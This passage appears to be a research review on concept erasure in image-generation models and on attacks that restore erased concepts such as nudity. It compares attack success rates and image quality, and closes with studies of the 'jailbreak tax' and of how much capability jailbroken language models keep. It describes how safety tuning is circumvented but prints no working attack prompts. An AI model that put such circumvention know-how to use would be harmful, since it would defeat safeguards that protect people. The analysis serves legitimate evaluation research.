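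SAGE provides a more direct test, because it adds two terms to DES's training that preserve the arrangement of the embeddings. The first penalises any fall in the spread $S_\theta$ below the original spread $S_0$, but allows it to grow:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_0 - S_\theta)$$

The second term preserves each harmless prompt's relative similarity to its 15 nearest neighbours. A simple version of this term made the model less safe. In a smaller test, Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 14.0 per cent of the time with the simple version, compared with 2.8 per cent with the final version. Harmless prompts can be slightly associated with nudity, so preserving all their original relationships can restore some of the suppressed concept. The final version largely prevents this by adding the vector for "nudity" to the tuned embeddings of harmless prompts before comparing them.

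With both terms, SAGE raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 75.4 and increased the average attack success rate only from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. The spread term alone gave a TIFA score of 74.5. The neighbour term alone gave a higher TIFA score than both terms together, 76.0, but also a higher attack success rate, 1.7 per cent.

This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the embeddings and image quality improved. But both terms keep the overall arrangement of harmless embeddings closer to the original, so the improvement may not come from spread specifically. The remedy also worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where SAGE's TIFA score was 75.7, compared with 79.1 for the unmodified model, and Ring-A-Bell prompts still succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time.

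Contracted embeddings can't explain the damage from methods that leave the text encoder unchanged. MACE is one of these, and its TIFA score of 62.6 is lower than AdvUnlearn's. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy doesn't apply to such methods.

The location of the damage also affects which faults can carry over to a recovered image. DES and AdvUnlearn leave the image network unchanged, so an input that gives it the right vectors could in principle produce an undamaged picture. ESD and MACE tune the image network, which draws every picture, including recovered ones, so faults on harmless prompts are likely to be a better guide to recovered images for these two methods.

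### Damage to related concepts

Most subjects in COCO's harmless captions have little to do with the erased concept. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested concepts closer to it. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts, related in four ways: things that look alike (such as cats and tigers), artists with similar styles, members of the same category (such as goldfish and guppies), and pairs that people often name together (such as the sun and moon). They tested ESD, UCE, Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt.

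When the requested object looked like the erased one, a CLIP-based classifier recognised it in 85.0 per cent of the unmodified model's images, 82.7 per cent after UCE, and between 64 and 67 per cent after the other four methods. Recognition of similar artists' styles fell further, from 69.0 per cent before tuning to 61.0 per cent after UCE, 27.4 per cent after AdvUnlearn and 22.8 per cent after Receler. AdvUnlearn's FID was nearly normal after it erased Van Gogh's style, and did not reflect such a loss.

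Pictures that still showed the right subject often had visible faults. Amara and colleagues describe misplaced body parts, cropped or shrunken subjects, nonsensical lettering and a general lack of sharpness. They measured these faults with RAHF, a model trained on human ratings to score artefacts and aesthetic appeal. A higher artefact score means fewer visible artefacts. The scores below are for concepts related to the erased one.

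| Model | Artefacts, cat erased | Aesthetics, cat erased | Artefacts, lock erased | Aesthetics, lock erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.71 | 80.93 | 85.23 | 76.72 |
| UCE | 72.44 | 73.77 | 78.88 | 78.50 |
| MACE | 73.50 | 71.80 | 72.79 | 77.22 |
| AdvUnlearn | 74.60 | 72.30 | 66.23 | 76.79 |

After the researchers erased cats, both scores fell for every method. After they erased locks, artefacts increased but the aesthetic scores stayed the same or rose slightly, so an aesthetic score alone would not have shown the damage. UCE preserved recognisable subjects best overall, but it had the worst artefact score after the erasure of cats. Both results are possible because a classifier can recognise a tiger even when the tuned model has drawn its legs in the wrong places.

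Eleven people from the researchers' institution compared pairs of images, one from the unmodified model and one from a model tuned with UCE or AdvUnlearn. In both comparisons, they preferred the overall quality of the unmodified model's images and found fewer distortions in them. For UCE, the difference in how well the images matched their prompts was smaller. The panel was small, but its preferences agree with the automatic scores.

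Amara and colleagues did not develop any of the five methods, so they had less reason to favour one than developers comparing their own method with rivals. Yousaf and colleagues, who developed SAGE, show a better picture from it next to distorted ones from MACE, STEREO and DES for the prompt "A horned owl with a graduation cap and diploma". Developers can choose prompts on which their rivals do badly, so such pictures show what can go wrong but not how often. EraseBench deliberately tests concepts that erasure is likely to disturb, so its scores probably overstate the damage to unrelated subjects.

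Protecting related concepts during training helps only partly. When Amara and colleagues erased cats and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the list of concepts to preserve, images of the related animals improved but still had artefacts. As the list grew, cats began to reappear. Protecting unrelated subjects, such as houses and boats, did not prevent the artefacts. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms worked better, improving the average artefact score for similar-looking objects from 71.9 to 78.3.

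### Removal or a broken model

Zhang and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only 7.04 per cent of nudity prompts against ScissorHands and 2.11 per cent against EraseDiff. But the two models had FIDs of 128.53 and 233.31, and they produced much the same images whatever the prompt. The researchers, who promote a competing method in the same paper, left both out of their main comparison for nudity.

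| Erased concept | ScissorHands, success rate (%) | ScissorHands, FID | EraseDiff, success rate (%) | EraseDiff, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.04 | 128.53 | 2.11 | 233.31 |
| Church | 6 | 68.02 | 52 | 17.46 |
| Parachute | 24 | 55.18 | 82 | 18.53 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 67.76 | 38 | 19.22 |
| Tench | 8 | 57.66 | 16 | 17.13 |

EraseDiff's FID was close to normal for all four objects, and the attack succeeded on 16 to 82 per cent of prompts for these objects. EraseDiff was nearly immune only for nudity, where the model had also stopped responding to ordinary requests. ScissorHands damaged the model for every concept and resisted the attack in most cases.

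For nudity, both models are better described as broken than as having successfully removed the concept. Removal requires that no combination of ordinary prompt and noise produces the concept, and that the model can still draw similar things. A model with nudity removed should still be able to draw clothed people, and one with churches removed should still draw houses and castles. Without this second condition, a model that drew the same grey texture for every prompt would count as having removed every concept.

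If a model meets the first condition only because it is broken, that result is also weak evidence about what its weights contain. The network may still hold what it learned about people but be unable to use it in response to a prompt. Further training on harmless pictures could test this. If the model quickly regained the ability to produce both ordinary images and nudity, the tuning had disrupted the model without removing the concept.

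The same problem affects the results of attacks on such models. ReLAPSe's 19 per cent success rate against EraseDiff could mean that the model can still generate nudity. But if that model was as damaged as the one tested in 2024, some of the detections may be NudeNet's false positives, and someone would have to look at the images to find out.

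## How recovered images compare with the unmodified model's

Most attack studies report how often a detector found the suppressed concept and print a few sample images. Fewer score image quality, and fewer still compare it with the unmodified model's. Researchers have measured fidelity only roughly. For detail, they give general quality scores and their own impressions of sample images. No measurements or systematic judgements of colour in recovered images were found.

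### Presence, match and appeal in one test

*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete quality results. The study ran 200 I2P prompts closely associated with nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on five tuned versions of it (UCE, ESD, MACE, SPM and Receler). On the tuned versions, it compared its own attack, BEAP, with UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell. BEAP used only the images that the tuned model returned.

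An image passes the joint test if OpenNSFW2 detects nudity, its ImageReward score for the original request exceeds 0.3, and its learned aesthetic score exceeds 0.4. Each table cell gives the percentage of prompts for which OpenNSFW2 detected nudity, followed after the slash by the percentage that passed the joint test.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
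| Unmodified | 50 / 17 | – | – | – |
| UCE | 6 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 60 / 10 | 99 / 28 |
| ESD | 46 / 17 | 55 / 0 | 61 / 32 | 95 / 69 |
| MACE | 12 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 22 / 10 | 97 / 42 |
| SPM | 46 / 15 | 60 / 0 | 68 / 22 | 99 / 72 |
| Receler | 26 / 9 | 61 / 0 | 70 / 20 | 99 / 55 |

Among images with detected nudity, those recovered by UnlearnDiffAtk met the two quality cutoffs about as often as the unmodified model's. The share was 33 per cent for UnlearnDiffAtk across the five tuned models and 34 per cent (17/50) for the unmodified model. UnlearnDiffAtk produced detected nudity for 22 to 70 per cent of prompts and passed the joint test of detection and quality for 10 to 32 per cent. The unmodified model passed the joint test for 17 per cent.

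ESD and SPM had suppressed very little on these prompts, so many of the images counted against them are ones the tuning never blocked. When only UCE, MACE and Receler are included, UnlearnDiffAtk's share falls to 26 per cent. The unmodified model's share is based on about 100 images, so a gap of 8 points could be due to chance.

The low baseline doesn't explain Ring-A-Bell's results. The detector found nudity for about 420 of the 1,000 combinations of prompt and tuned model, and none of those images passed the joint test. About 140 would have passed at the unmodified model's rate.

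The next table shows where Ring-A-Bell's images fell short. Each cell gives the average aesthetic score, then the average ImageReward, for all the images, including those without nudity.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.447 / 0.320 | – | – | – |
| UCE | 0.296 / 0.333 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.382 / 0.226 | 0.413 / 0.282 |
| ESD | 0.430 / 0.330 | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.425 / 0.250 | 0.489 / 0.359 |
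| MACE | 0.381 / 0.283 | 0.38 / 0.16 | 0.429 / 0.228 | 0.478 / 0.296 |
| SPM | 0.451 / 0.341 | 0.37 / 0.14 | 0.438 / 0.234 | 0.506 / 0.328 |
| Receler | 0.458 / 0.367 | 0.35 / 0.13 | 0.425 / 0.229 | 0.500 / 0.327 |

Ring-A-Bell's ImageReward scores are roughly half those of the tuned models, or less. Its aesthetic scores are also lower for ESD, SPM and Receler, but they are level for MACE and higher for UCE, contrary to Komaei Koma and colleagues' statement that Ring-A-Bell scores below the tuned models.

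UnlearnDiffAtk's images scored slightly lower than the unmodified model's for aesthetics (0.42 on average) and 27 per cent lower on ImageReward (0.23). BEAP's images scored higher than the unmodified model's for aesthetics (0.48) and about the same on ImageReward (0.32).

ImageReward seems to depend little on whether the concept is present. UCE cut detected nudity from 50 to 6 per cent for ordinary prompts, yet its ImageReward was slightly higher than the unmodified model's. Many I2P prompts don't explicitly ask for nudity, so an image can match the request without it. So the low scores for Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk probably come from other problems, such as a wrong setting or visible defects.

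UCE had the lowest joint rate under BEAP, 28 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the generally poor quality of UCE's images, citing both the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Only the aesthetic score supports this explanation, since UCE's ImageReward for ordinary prompts is normal. The aesthetic problem may also be limited to nudity-related prompts, because UCE's FID on everyday captions was close to the unmodified model's in the AdvUnlearn comparison. UCE's aesthetic scores were higher under every attack than with ordinary prompts, so its least attractive images were those it produced while suppressing the concept.

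### Golf balls as a harmless test case

Komaei Koma and colleagues ran a smaller test with golf balls as the erased concept. They used 50 prompts and checked each image for a golf ball with a ResNet-50 classifier. The numbers are again the detection rate and the joint rate, in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | BEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98 / 64 | – | – |
| UCE | 88 / 54 | 94 / 48 | 100 / 84 |
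| Receler | 0 / 0 | 8 / 2 | 92 / 66 |

Receler provides the cleaner comparison because it had suppressed golf balls for every ordinary prompt, so every golf ball image BEAP produced is a recovery. These images passed the joint test for 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 64 per cent for the unmodified model. With 50 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced no acceptable images for nudity, but they did for 48 per cent of requests for golf balls, which UCE had barely suppressed. When a concept is barely suppressed, Ring-A-Bell's altered wording may do only limited harm to the images.

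A golf ball is also an easy subject because it has one part and a simple shape. A classifier may recognise it on a fairway even if the dimples are smeared. A church would be a harder test of quality because a tuned model can misplace its towers, windows and doors.

### The effect of selecting successes

BEAP's results come from the best images found by a search that was guided by the two quality scores and could examine dozens of images per prompt. The unmodified model had only one image per prompt, with no selection. Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores measure how well BEAP met its own goals and are not an independent evaluation.

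BEAP's higher joint rates don't show that tuned models produce better images than the unmodified model. If each new seed gave the unmodified model an independent 17 per cent chance of passing the joint test for any prompt, ten seeds would give it an 84 per cent chance of at least one pass, compared with BEAP's highest joint rate for nudity of 72 per cent. The real gain from ten seeds would be smaller, because some prompts are harder than others.

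Selection also raises average scores. If the aesthetic scores of a model's church images follow a bell curve with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of ten images will score about 5.8 on average. A tuned model whose church images averaged half a point lower could still appear to outperform the unmodified model if only the tuned model's images were selected this way.

Averaging scores over only the successful images can also make a stronger attack look worse. Suppose one attack recovers a church for 10 of 100 prompts, with an average score of 6.0. A stronger attack recovers the same 10 churches equally well and another 50 that score 5.0. The stronger attack's average is then only 5.2.

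The success averages in *Erased but Exploitable* cover only images that passed the joint test. The unmodified model averaged 0.471 for aesthetics and 0.437 for ImageReward, compared with 0.480 and 0.410 for BEAP and 0.420 and 0.322 for UnlearnDiffAtk. UnlearnDiffAtk's passing images therefore exceeded the cutoffs by much less than the unmodified model's, although a similar share of its detected images passed.

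These averages omit recovered images of very low quality, because the joint test excludes them. The averages over all attempts, by contrast, include images in which the concept never returned. The most useful average for comparing recovered images would cover every image in which the concept is present, whatever its quality, but the paper does not report it.

At least one of the published success figures must also be wrong. The few images from MACE that passed with ordinary prompts have average scores of 0.380 and 0.273, but each image had to exceed 0.4 and 0.3 to pass. For Ring-A-Bell, the paper prints success averages of zero because no image passed, so those zeros don't measure image quality.

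### Fidelity

Neither ImageReward nor the aesthetic score measures fidelity directly. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) measures it more directly, reporting FID between the tuned models' output and images that a model without safeguards generated from the original prompts. The tests covered models tuned with MACE and SafeGen and used three sets of 100 prompts for sexual content.

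Without an attack, FID was between 213 and 222 for MACE and between 255 and 289 for SafeGen. With altered prompts from several attacks, the ranges were 193 to 257 for MACE and 226 to 289 for SafeGen. The attacks therefore moved the tuned models' images little or no closer to the unmodified model's, and sometimes moved them further away.

The study also includes something close to the two-by-two comparison of prompts and models. It used one of the attacks against a keyword filter, which blocks prompts but leaves the image model unchanged. Images from prompts that got past the filter had an FID of 158 to 164, which includes the effect of different wording but not of tuning. With the same attack, FID was 204 to 228 for MACE and 233 to 254 for SafeGen. For each prompt set, MACE was 40 to 70 points further from the reference than the filtered model, and SafeGen was 75 to 90 points further.

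Sample size doesn't explain this gap. FID tends to be higher for smaller sets, and the filtered sets had 70 to 91 images each, compared with 100 for the tuned models. But all of these sets are very small for FID, so the absolute values mean little. Part of the gap may come from different starting models, because the filter protected SDXL-Turbo, while the researchers used MACE's and SafeGen's models as published.

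The FIDs for the tuned models include images in which the attack failed. CLIPScores for MACE were slightly lower with this attack than with the original prompts, which suggests that the attack often didn't restore the requested content. Images without that content will differ from the unmodified model's, so the images in which it was recovered could be closer to that model's than the FIDs indicate.

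*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) reports CLIPScores for recovered images and for images from the original Stable Diffusion model. Across four erasure tasks, the original model averaged 31.8. Over the same tasks and six tuning methods, UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 28.0 (12 per cent lower) and P4D averaged 25.0 (21 per cent lower). The paper's proposed attack reached 30.28, but it gives the model an image as well as a prompt, so the image may supply part of the content.

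The paper compares each image with its "corresponding text prompt". If that prompt is the altered wording rather than the original request, its odd phrases could lower the scores of good images. Otherwise, a drop of this size more likely reflects missing content than lost fine texture.

Painting styles can also be recovered only in part. Kolton and colleagues' Van Gogh success rates given earlier, 44 per cent for ReLAPSe and 32 per cent for UnlearnDiffAtk after ESD, count only pictures for which a classifier ranked the style first. The classifier ranked it among the top three for 94 and 76 per cent, respectively. So about half of the prompts produced pictures that resembled Van Gogh's work but for which the classifier ranked another style higher. The comparison does not include the unmodified model, and the classifier might sometimes confuse that model's Van Gogh pictures with related styles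 too.

### Detail

The available evidence on images recovered with altered prompts consists of general scores and visual impressions. No study discussed here measures the sharpness, texture, anatomy or number of parts in these images, and short literature searches found no such measurements.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* explains that FID on everyday captions may miss a loss of quality that occurs only when prompts contain the target concept, so it applies an aesthetic score to images from those prompts. This makes the test more relevant to recovery, but an aesthetic score can still miss visible artefacts, as it did in EraseBench when the erased concept was locks.

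BEAP's higher aesthetic scores don't show that its images have correct anatomy or sharp edges. UnlearnDiffAtk's lower ImageReward scores could come from smeared surfaces, missing objects or the wrong background.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also describe their sample images, calling Ring-A-Bell's distorted and often lacking in structure and realism, and BEAP's coherent and of high quality. Their scores support a difference between the two attacks, but the researchers developed one of the attacks and chose the samples. Kolton and colleagues print images from several attacks so that readers can compare "visual fidelity", but they give no quality score with them.

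Human ratings could fill this gap. In the closest example, *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), four people judged only whether each of 200 images matched the original request fully, partly or not at all. Their ratings generally rose with CLIPScore. The raters did not compare defects or overall quality with the unmodified model's images, and the attacks targeted safety filters instead of tuned weights.

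Tuning damages ordinary images, which gives some reason to expect faults in recovered ones, but a fault in images of tigers or owls doesn't prove that a recovered image of a church has the same fault.

### Colour

None of these studies measures the saturation, colour cast or palette of images recovered with altered prompts, and a short literature search found no others that do. It is therefore unknown whether recovered images are more vivid, duller or differently tinted than the unmodified model's. Sample figures can't answer this question, because researchers choose them for other reasons and different prompts can change the lighting and objects.

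The closest observation comes from *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure. When asked for an orange, models tuned with MACE, UCE and ESD to erase apples drew orange-coloured images that lacked the fruit's characteristic features. Colour can evidently survive the loss of shape and texture. But this is a judgement by eye about a related concept, with no attack, so it doesn't show what colours a recovered apple would have.

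BEAP's quality scores can't replace a colour measurement. Fang and colleagues found that ImageReward scores can rise when someone makes a photograph unnaturally vivid, so a recovered image could score as well as one from the unmodified model either because its colours are right or because they are exaggerated.

Colour is one of the easier properties to measure because average saturation requires no detector or human raters. Attributing a colour difference to the tuning would still require the controls described earlier.

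### Whether recovery must reduce quality

Recovered images could be worse than the unmodified model's because tuning has reduced the model's ability to draw the concept, in which case every recovery would lose some quality, whatever the prompt. Alternatively, most of the loss could come from crude prompts and general damage to the model. A better prompt on a less damaged model would then restore the concept at close to its original quality.

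The quality of images recovered from Receler depends on the attack. With the same tuned weights, average ImageReward was 0.13 under Ring-A-Bell and 0.33 under BEAP, compared with 0.32 for the unmodified model. Selection may inflate BEAP's score, but a search can only select images that the tuned model can produce. For 55 per cent of the nudity prompts, Receler's weights could still produce an image that met the detector cutoff and both quality cutoffs. Recovery therefore need not reduce quality enough to fail those cutoffs.

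A smaller loss of quality could still affect every recovered image. BEAP's passing images had a slightly lower average ImageReward than the unmodified model's, even after a search that favoured high scores. The cutoffs are also far too coarse to detect, for example, slightly blurred brickwork. Equal scores show that the images are similar in the properties the scores measure.

The tuning itself also seems to affect image quality. Under both UnlearnDiffAtk and BEAP, UCE's images had the lowest aesthetic scores of the five tuned models. But the study didn't test altered prompts on the unmodified model, so its results can't show exactly how much of the difference from that model's images comes from the prompts and how much from the tuning.

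Crude wording only partly explains poor images. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares attacks on violence prompts using FID and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. MMA-Diffusion's prompts had a perplexity above 23,000, but its images had the lowest (best) FID, 100. DACA's prompts read much more naturally, with a perplexity of 54, yet its images had an FID of 228. An awkward prompt may preserve most of the information the image model needs, which a fluent one may lose by describing a different scene.

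These FIDs include only images from successful attacks, so a less successful attack usually has a smaller and more biased sample. But success rates can't explain every difference in FID. MMA-Diffusion succeeded for 58.8 per cent of prompts and SneakyPrompt for 56.4 per cent, yet their FIDs were 100 and 233. Two versions of the paper's own attack have the same FID, 102.41, despite success rates of 74.6 and 84.8 per cent, so one of those FIDs may be a copying error.

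### The jailbreak tax in language models

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question more directly in language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The paper measured whether the resulting answers were as good as the model's answers before it learned to refuse.

They needed questions with known answers, so they used topics such as school mathematics and made the models treat them as forbidden. For some models they added an instruction to refuse, and for others they used further training. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and measured accuracy only on the questions that the model answered. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

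$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy, and JailUtil is the accuracy of the answers the jailbreak obtained. If the original model gets 90 per cent of questions right and the jailbroken model gets 45 per cent right, the tax is 50 per cent. Refusals don't count towards JailUtil, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

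The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. One that rewrites the prompt reduced accuracy on mathematics by as much as 92 per cent, while others caused almost no loss. A jailbreak's success rate didn't predict the size of the loss. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks obtained answers to more than 99 per cent of the questions, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

Nikolić and colleagues also checked whether teaching the models to refuse had damaged their abilities. Accuracy on unrelated subjects hardly changed, and a jailbreak that directly reversed the refusal instruction restored the original performance. The other jailbreaks, not the safety measure, therefore caused the drop in performance. In image models, by contrast, safety tuning often makes ordinary images worse.

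More capable models may also lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 per cent. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 per cent. However, Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared LLaMA 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

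The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encode the question, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that added more text to the question tended to cause greater losses. An image model could have a similar problem if its text encoder misses part of a reworded request, but these experiments didn't test image models.

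The golf-ball results allow a rough calculation of the same tax for images. Among images with a detected golf ball, 65 per cent of those from the unmodified model (64/98) met both quality cutoffs, compared with 72 per cent of those that BEAP recovered from Receler (66/92). This gives a tax of about −10 per cent. BEAP's selection of images, along with chance in a test of 50 prompts, is a more likely explanation for the higher rate than an improvement from suppressing and recovering golf balls.
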